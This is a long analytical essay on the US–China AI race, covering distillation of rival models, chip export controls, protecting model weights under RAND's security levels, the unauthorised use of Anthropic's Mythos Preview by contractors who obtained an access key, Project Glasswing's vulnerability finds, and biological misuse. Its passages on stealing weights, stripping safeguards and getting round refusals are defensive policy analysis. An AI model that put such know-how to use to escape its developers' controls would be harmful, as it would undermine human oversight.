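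Catching up also takes less computing power over time. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so a follower who waits a year would need about a third as much computing power to reach the same capability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Releasing a model's weights helps even more people. Developers who download an open-weight model can build on it and use their chips to improve it. Chinese companies now publish many of the best open-weight models, which helps their competitors in China and abroad, including American companies.

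### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If it can also see the steps the stronger model took to reach each answer, it can copy some of the reasoning. This is much cheaper than learning what a good answer looks like by trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

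OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, which means training on their outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Decoder reported that White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's work after Kimi K3 came out. Heffernan reports that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

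The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a copier would learn less about hacking from them. The weakness doesn't prove distillation, though, since the developer might also have spent less effort on hacking.

Rough estimates suggest that copying cuts America's lead by about half. Heffernan reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that America's advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China close roughly half of that gap. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely, but it attributes the difference to all forms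 of drafting, not just distillation. If ChinaTalk is right, better defences against distillation would restore only part of the lost lead.

American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that such measures, together with tighter chip rules, could leave Chinese models nine months behind. It also gives newer Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one. Some of that gap comes from recent changes to the index's methods that put Chinese models at a disadvantage.

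### Computing power and export controls

The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours. It seems odd that such an advantage buys so little time, but the arithmetic is simple. If both sides' effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the rate Aschenbrenner estimated, and they use their chips equally well, a developer with R times less computing power trails by

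lag = 12 × log₁₀(R) months

For R = 16 this gives 14 months, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate. Halving the American advantage to eight would shorten the lead by only 3.6 months, and doubling it to 32 would lengthen the lead by the same amount. ChinaTalk uses the same logic to argue that American companies could slow down by giving up a large share of their computing power and still keep the lead. It also follows that stopping all copying, if that were possible, would lengthen the lead by more than doubling the chip advantage would.

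The Biden administration began its broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022, and they have clearly made chips scarce in China. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected the largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's largest. That is a ratio of 7.5, well below the ratio of 16 for computing power. If Chinese companies got as much computing power per dollar as American ones, the formula would put them about four months closer. This comparison is crude, because one year's spending is not the whole stock of chips, and Chinese companies would presumably spend more if they could buy better ones.

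The chip controls had large loopholes. Chinese companies rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and smugglers brought others into China. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, then delayed releases because it had lost access to chips. If so, this is some of the best evidence that controls can slow a Chinese developer, though it concerns only one company's release schedule.

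Opponents argue that export controls give China a reason to make its own chips. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, calls the controls misguided. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, preferred Chinese AI that runs on American chips to a Chinese industry that can do without them. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips. Such a shift may weaken the controls over ten years, but that matters less to anyone who expects AGI within three. The more immediate problem for supporters is that the controls limit chips, while followers close about half of the resulting gap by other means.

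### Keeping the best models inside

A leader might try to stop rivals from copying its best models by not releasing them, which would also make the gap harder for outsiders to measure. If American companies started holding back every new model for six months, the visible gap would shrink at first, because Chinese developers would keep improving while the newest public American model stayed the same. The real gap, between the models inside American companies and the best Chinese ones, would not have changed.

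Later the real gap would probably grow, because Chinese developers cannot query a model that nobody outside the company can use. ChinaTalk supposes that drafting, or learning from the leader's released models, saves Chinese laboratories about six months. On that assumption, delaying release by six months would deprive them of about six months of material to learn from. They would then be roughly six months behind the released models again, and about twelve months behind the unreleased ones.

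Even with secrecy, staff would still change jobs, ideas would spread, and a thief could take the weights. The companies would also lose sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese competitors would necessarily gain them. Foreign governments would have to guess how far ahead the United States was.

### Is China racing to AGI?

The argument for being first usually assumes that China is trying to be first too. Chinese companies compete hard to make better models, but it is much less clear that the Chinese state wants to reach AGI before America does.

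Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI is "being run between U.S. companies." They found that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that China's leaders had not made it a national target. The state's priority was to spread AI through the economy, and they saw no sign of an investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

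Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan from March 2026 mentions it only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. Beijing has not pooled the country's chips, which it would have to do for a serious state project. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", and Transformer quotes him naming efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Some leading Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body, so they do not expect larger language models to achieve it.

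Transformer also finds that companies benefited from talking about a race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" and, like Rendall and colleagues, fears that the idea could start a real race.

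But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and presented a roadmap to superintelligence. By some estimates, China's big technology companies are raising their investment by more than 80% a year. Americans privately invested 23 times as much in AI as the Chinese did in 2025, but Heffernan notes that Chinese state funds make this comparison unreliable. A government could also leave a secret project out of its published plans, though it would have trouble hiding the chips the project used.

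American officials disagree about what the race is. Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counted. He also said that winning means having the world run on American technology, which is a contest for customers. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Someone who holds that view can still want to beat China, but not for Aschenbrenner's reasons.

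On balance, the critics are right about the Chinese state's aims for now, and supporters are right that these could change quickly. A country that only wants cheap, useful AI will still build models about half a year behind America's, so China's modest aims do little to prolong the American lead. They do weaken the argument that the United States has no choice but to race.

Whatever China's aims are, people in Washington may still worry about losing the lead. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI asked people there how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that worry about China is largely psychological. Tests have repeatedly found Chinese models behind, yet people keep finding new reasons to think that China is about to win.

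### Two races that were partly imagined

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the physicists who had fled Hitler knew how good their former colleagues were. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable. But in June 1942 Werner Heisenberg and others told Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and Speer supported only modest work on a reactor. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project two months later.

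In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist to leave because of the news. By then the United States had spent most of the money and had another enemy to use the weapon against, so the project no longer depended on a race with Germany.

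The "missile gap" was an intelligence error. After the Sputnik satellite launch in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles within about four years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 campaign. Satellite photographs then showed that the forecast was far too high, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Although the United States was ahead, it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union kept building too, and by 1970 it had more long-range missiles than the United States.

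AI capabilities should be easier to assess than in either of those cases, because anyone can test a released Chinese model. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, so a mistake about what such a model can do need not last four years. There is no equivalent test for a government's intentions, or for a model that it keeps to itself.

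## Whether a project can keep its models from being stolen

A six-month lead ends early if a rival steals the leader's best model. American developers cannot yet protect their models from a determined attempt by a state such as China, and the target date for the main effort to develop such protection is 2028 or 2029. Anyone who builds AGI before then will probably have to do it with weaker protection.

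A thief could take a developer's model weights, training methods or research plans. Plans show which experiments failed and what the developer will try next, so a rival can avoid some approaches that don't work. Weights are the most immediately useful, because a thief can run the model without paying to train it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Nobody monitors how the thief uses the model, and he can remove its safeguards.

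*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The measured American lead is under a year, but an intelligence explosion could stretch it to years. A tenfold speed-up would turn a six-month lead into a gap of 60 months of ordinary progress. If the rival stole the model a week after the speed-up began, the gap would be only about ten weeks. A rival with fewer chips would fall behind again because it could run fewer copies, but it could also steal the next model.

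### Guarding files and guarding ideas

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. Staff can work with the model through software that lets them use the weights without copying them. A developer can also limit how much data leaves the system. If the weights take up two terabytes and the system can send out one megabyte a second, copying them takes at least 23 days. At ten kilobytes a second, it takes more than six years. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also aims to stretch the time needed for secret copying, from minutes or hours to days or years. But a very low limit is impractical for a model with millions of customers, because it has to send out a lot of text. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about whether such limits work and how much they would hinder legitimate use.

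Training methods are harder to guard because the same method may exist in code on a laptop, in a document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism behind today's language models, for example, is simple enough that someone could have given it away in casual conversation. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up people, information and computers so that few individuals know the whole method.

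A rival that steals a method can use it to improve every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give it only one finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year overall, stealing a year's worth of methods would move a rival forward by nearly six months. The rival would need chips and skilled engineers to use the methods. Chinese developers have the engineers and some of the chips, so a leader that protected only its weights could still lose much of its lead.

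### RAND's five levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, including hacking, bribery and armed break-ins. It also sorted attackers by their resources and described the security needed to stop each group. These security levels, SL1 to SL5, have become the usual way to discuss the problem.

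| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal staff | Few people with access, software that prevents copying, monitoring of insiders |
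| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

The attacks that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop differ mainly in how badly a state wants the model. Leading states can carry out the SL4 kind more than 100 times a year, but they mount only a handful of the SL5 kind. A rival that believed AGI would bring decisive power would surely make stealing it a top priority, so the more convincing the case for racing is, the more certain it is that the project needs SL5.

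The experts RAND consulted agreed about its lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some said that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Strong security in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Good software, for example, will not stop an employee who takes a bribe.

### Where the companies stand

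The *Financial Times* has reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anthropic admitted in a risk report that its protections would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and it did not think any leading developer could stop them yet. This admission is more persuasive than the unnamed sources because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness.

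The companies commit to little more in their written policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 by the time AI can replace top research teams or greatly speed up AI progress. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because less careful developers would then set the pace, but it promises ambitious research into unconventional defences. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, criticised earlier policies from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI made no concrete security commitments even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely.

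OpenAI has since tightened its defences. It keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection, and employees can see only the projects they have clearance for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The number of people who need some access is still a problem for every developer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that training a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to its weights. Some of RAND's experts thought a developer could not secure its weights unless it limited access to a few dozen people at most, but others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

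Contractors add to the number of people who might steal a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at companies that label Anthropic's training data got hold of an access key, which let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. They did not take any weights. Anthropic found out only when an outsider tipped it off in April 2026, and it cut off their access within 90 minutes.

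The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Leading models have leaked, though, in one case and arguably a second by RAND's count, involving models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft may go unnoticed. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

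### What it would take to stop a state

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading companies, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, so that companies could then switch to it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of the requirements. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and with techniques years ahead of anything publicly known.

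Much of the delay comes from the need for new buildings that block stray electronic signals, and for chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Chip makers take years to design such features, so developers have to ask for them early. If AGI arrives by 2027, as Aschenbrenner expected, these defences will not be ready in time.

Nevo estimates that building full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is affordable compared with what the largest American cloud companies already spend on AI. The bigger drawback is probably that the security measures would slow research. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the computers that hold the weights have no connection to the internet, and all code must pass tests before it runs on them. Each group of these computers must stay in one building, and staff must carry large amounts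 of data between buildings on encrypted drives. This might rule out training a model across several sites, which some developers do to get enough chips and electricity. Protecting ideas as strictly would also mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations.

Nobody has measured how much these security measures would slow a frontier developer down, but even a modest slowdown matters in a close contest. Suppose SL5 cuts the pace of research by a fifth. A company with a one- or two-month lead over its nearest American competitor would lose it in five to ten months. If every American company slowed down equally, a seven-month lead over China would last almost three years. The country can therefore tolerate a slowdown that no single company can, provided the security rules apply to every company. Nevo similarly warns of a race to the bottom, in which heavy spending on security puts a company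 at a disadvantage unless its competitors do the same.

### The spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had the money and secrecy that supporters of a government AGI project want. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know they were helping to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. The weapons laboratory stood on an isolated mesa at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where censors read the scientists' mail. Harry Truman did not get a full briefing until after he became president in April 1945.

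All this kept the bomb secret from Germany, Japan and nearly all Americans, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, came to the project with a group of British scientists, and Groves relied on Britain's assurance that it had vetted them. Fuchs worked on the plutonium bomb, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it. Theodore Hall, a physicist who had joined at 18, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviets. Compartmentalisation could not have stopped Fuchs, because he needed much of what he gave away to do his job.

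The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The historian David Holloway estimates that the American monopoly, which lasted 49 months, would have lasted one or two years longer without espionage. A congressional committee concluded in 1951 that spies had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. Other historians think the spies made less difference, because the Soviets could not test any design until they had found enough uranium and made plutonium from it.

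Stolen AI weights would be more useful to a thief than Klaus Fuchs's description of the atomic bomb was to Stalin. The Soviets needed four years to turn stolen designs into a weapon, whereas a state with enough suitable chips could run a stolen model almost immediately. Fuchs's espionage was closer to stealing a training method, which also requires the thief to have materials and skilled people.

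Secrecy slowed the American work too. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to let the scientists there discuss one another's problems at regular meetings. The meetings helped the research, but a spy could learn more from them. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled a team of young technicians who ran calculations without knowing what they were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. They had also gained experience by then, so secrecy does not account for the whole difference.

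Secrecy could also be dangerous. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stored enriched uranium in ways that could have set off a chain reaction, because nobody had told them about the risk. An AGI project that hid its models' faults from most of its staff could make similar mistakes.

### Would a government project be safer?

Supporters of a government project are right that a government can take security measures that companies cannot. Its investigators can look further into an applicant's past, and its intelligence agencies may know who is planning an attack. It can put data centres under military guard and have its best hackers test them. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting will be good enough for SL5, and RAND expects that reaching that level will take help from the national security agencies.

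But those agencies have lost secrets of their own. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency. North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which infected about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had taken. Schulte had a security clearance and worked in a guarded building on an isolated network. Like model weights, the leaked tools were software, and the agencies could not get them back.

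A large project also has to trust many people, even if merging several developers leaves fewer sites to guard. Hiring only citizens would not solve this. A rule against foreign-born scientists would have kept out Fuchs, but also Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, and it would have let in Hall and Greenglass, who were both born in New York. American AI companies also depend heavily on researchers from abroad, including China.

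A government project would not be secure from its first day. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and protect it from an operation that a state has made a top priority. A president who quickly took over the leading companies would inherit their buildings, chips and staff, and new secure sites would still take years to build.

The government could help secure the models without owning them. A separate RAND study describes several ways, including mandatory standards for developers of high-risk models and security approval for companies that supply AI to federal agencies. Gupta quotes Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, as saying that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" about security.

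## Whether a leader could stop others from misusing AI

Supporters of racing expect the leader to protect other people as well as itself by stopping terrorists, criminals and hostile governments from using AI to do harm. A leader could try to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading (denial), fix weaknesses before others can exploit them (defence), or use its power to stop others from building or using dangerous systems (enforcement). Denial and defence can provide months of protection, more against hacking than against biological weapons. Enforcement might last longer, but it would take far more power than any lead measured so far is likely to give.

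### Denial

To deny others a capability, a developer has to notice that its model has it, withhold the model or block that use, and prevent theft of the weights. This works only until someone else builds an equivalent model, which will happen sooner or later.

The leader can stay ahead indefinitely and still lose its monopoly on each capability in turn. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips and algorithms keep making it cheaper to train a model to a given standard. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a well-known test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people can therefore afford any given capability, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train better models than before, which it calls the performance effect. A large company might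 get a dangerous capability first, followed by a medium-sized firm and then an individual, but by then the large company would have something much stronger.

Hacking ability is especially hard to keep from others because it comes with ordinary programming skill. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model learned to break into software through general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Any developer that wants to sell a very good programming assistant will probably end up with a model that is also good at hacking, even if it steals nothing from the leader.

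Trying to keep a dangerous idea secret can also spread it, as Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. To convince them he had to explain the danger, which spread the idea. An AI developer that announces it has withheld a model for safety reasons likewise tells its rivals what is possible.

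Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model, because nobody can recall the copies. The best open-weight models have been about four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, so a leader that withholds its own model keeps that level of hacking ability from others for roughly half a year, unless its followers hold back too. How much withholding helps therefore depends mostly on what defenders do in that time.

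### How much defenders can fix in time

Pilz and colleagues call the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". Suppose that defenders fix half of the remaining weaknesses every h months. After t months they have fixed

share fixed = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

The table uses assumed repair speeds, with four and seven months as the length of the critical period.

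| Time to fix half of what remains (h) | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months | Time to fix 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 80% | 13 months |
| 12 months | 21% | 33% | 52 months |

Faster repairs help more here than a longer lead. Defenders who take three months to fix half of the weaknesses get further in four months than slower defenders do in seven. But even fixing 80% may not be enough. If there were 1,000 serious weaknesses, 200 would remain, and an attacker may need only one of them.

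The formula treats all weaknesses alike, which makes the defenders' task look harder than it is. Roughly 95,000 software flaws were catalogued in 2026 up to mid-November, but the US government added only about 200 to its list of flaws that attackers have used, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Defenders who can guess which flaws attackers will use can fix those first.

A better AI model does not guarantee better defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leader's advantage shrinks if its models approach a ceiling beyond which more capability makes little practical difference. Even then, the leader could run many more copies of its model than a criminal could. The leader would also need permission to use its AI defensively, because an AI that protects hospitals needs access to their networks, and one that protects people from manipulation might have to read their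 messages.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic tried this kind of defence in April 2026. It announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to about 50 organisations, which used it to find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

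Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners using the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as claimed.

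Repairs were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic expected many more patches and said its count missed some that maintainers had made without announcing them.

The backlog was still there in the autumn. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November, Anthropic claimed 37,966 finds. Its public register contained 5,276 confirmed flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, and listed 217 (about 4%) as fixed. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries and marked 15 as fixed. If maintainers had known about all the confirmed flaws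 since April, h would be nearly ten years. The true figure must be lower, since Anthropic reported many flaws only recently and the register misses unannounced fixes, but it is very unlikely to be near three months.

Some of the reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

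Large companies coped better because they employ people to fix their own code. According to Hackaday, Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, or nearly 500 a month, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Oracle started publishing its main security updates monthly instead of quarterly.

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Anyone who takes weeks to update may therefore be in more danger after a patch comes out than before. Defence depends on how quickly users install fixes, and they install them more slowly than companies publish them.

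Rivals caught up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability in the same month as Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The best downloadable models took longer. Kimi K3 was still far behind in July, while the October estimate for GLM-5.3 put it roughly where the American leaders had been in spring. Defenders therefore had about half a year before anyone could download a model with close to this capability, which is consistent with the measured lag.

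OpenAI chose a different kind of restriction in September, when it classified GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. It released the model, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capability. Customers can still use Astra for everything else, but this approach relies on the refusals working every time. Anthropic's approach is safer against users who can get around refusals, but it also kept Mythos Preview from most defenders. Even after Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, only about 200 had access, while the company thinks hundreds of thousands will need the most advanced tools. The restriction also failed to stop a few contractors from using Mythos Preview without permission for about two weeks.

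### When more effort helps the defender

AI increases the effort that both attackers and defenders can put into finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model what happens when both sides do more. Suppose that a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed, so on average it has

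usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender has missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25, and if each finds 90, it has 9 again. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after that, because the two sides mostly find different flaws at first, but eventually the defender has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for armies defending a border, where a small army leaves gaps and a large one can cover the whole line.

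A leader can improve on this by giving defenders the better AI model first. If defenders find 90 flaws and fix them all, an attacker who finds 50 can use only 5. But Glasswing's maintainers could not keep up with the flaws that were found. If defenders fix only 10 of the 90, the attacker can use 45. Both figures assume that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, which is optimistic for software that changes every week.

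If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defender, who is more likely to have already found the flaws that the attacker discovers. There is some evidence of this overlap. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has several times seen AI tools find a security bug that another researcher then found independently. Overlap makes it more useful to fix the flaws an AI finds, and more dangerous to leave them unfixed, than if discoveries were random.

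Only organisations that pay for defence will get the long-term security benefits of AI. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing. Microsoft may eventually fix nearly all its serious security flaws, but a small water company with old equipment and no security staff probably won't. AI could in time make well-run software much safer than it is now, but a six-month lead covers only the start of that process, when attackers may gain the most.

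### Why biology is harder

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can protect millions of people from a new virus that quickly. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but the United States did not authorise the vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. The World Health Organization estimates that about three million people had died by the end of the year. An AI that shortened the design work to minutes would have saved only a few days. Even the fastest vaccine development in history took longer than a seven-month lead, and it could start only once scientists knew which virus they were fighting.

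Pilz and colleagues therefore think that biology may favour attackers even when defenders have the better AI. A very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a slightly weaker model had designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The danger might not come from a leading developer. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the language model GPT-3 in the same year. A small laboratory could afford to train a specialised model of that size, and another developer's lead in large general models would not prevent it.

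How much AI helps someone do the physical work is less clear. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks representing the main steps of making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

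The result is reassuring about mid-2025 models but is little guide to later ones. With so few people finishing in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. The trial also tested novices. A trained biologist would need different help and might make better use of it. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

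Developers' assessments have since become more worrying. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, concludes that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. The conclusion is consistent with the trial, because a well-resourced group already has the laboratory skills that novices lack. But it is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and no outside experiment of similar quality to the trial supports it.

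The best protection may be to control materials rather than knowledge. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. Bostrom suggests going further and having a few closely monitored providers make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Such rules would have to cover every country with suppliers, but governments could adopt them now, without building AGI first.

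### Enforcement and the vulnerable world

If a capability spreads and nobody can defend against it, the remaining option is to stop people from using it. Bostrom gives the best-known argument for preparing to do this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey, meaning a mix of good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

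Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would be hopeless, and some people would use the bomb even if they were sure to be caught. If only one person in a million were like that, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide.

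Bostrom concludes that general protection against misuse would need extremely effective policing within countries and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with AI monitoring the recordings for signs of an attack. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. If one country refused, people could still prepare attacks there, so some authority would have to be able to overrule it.

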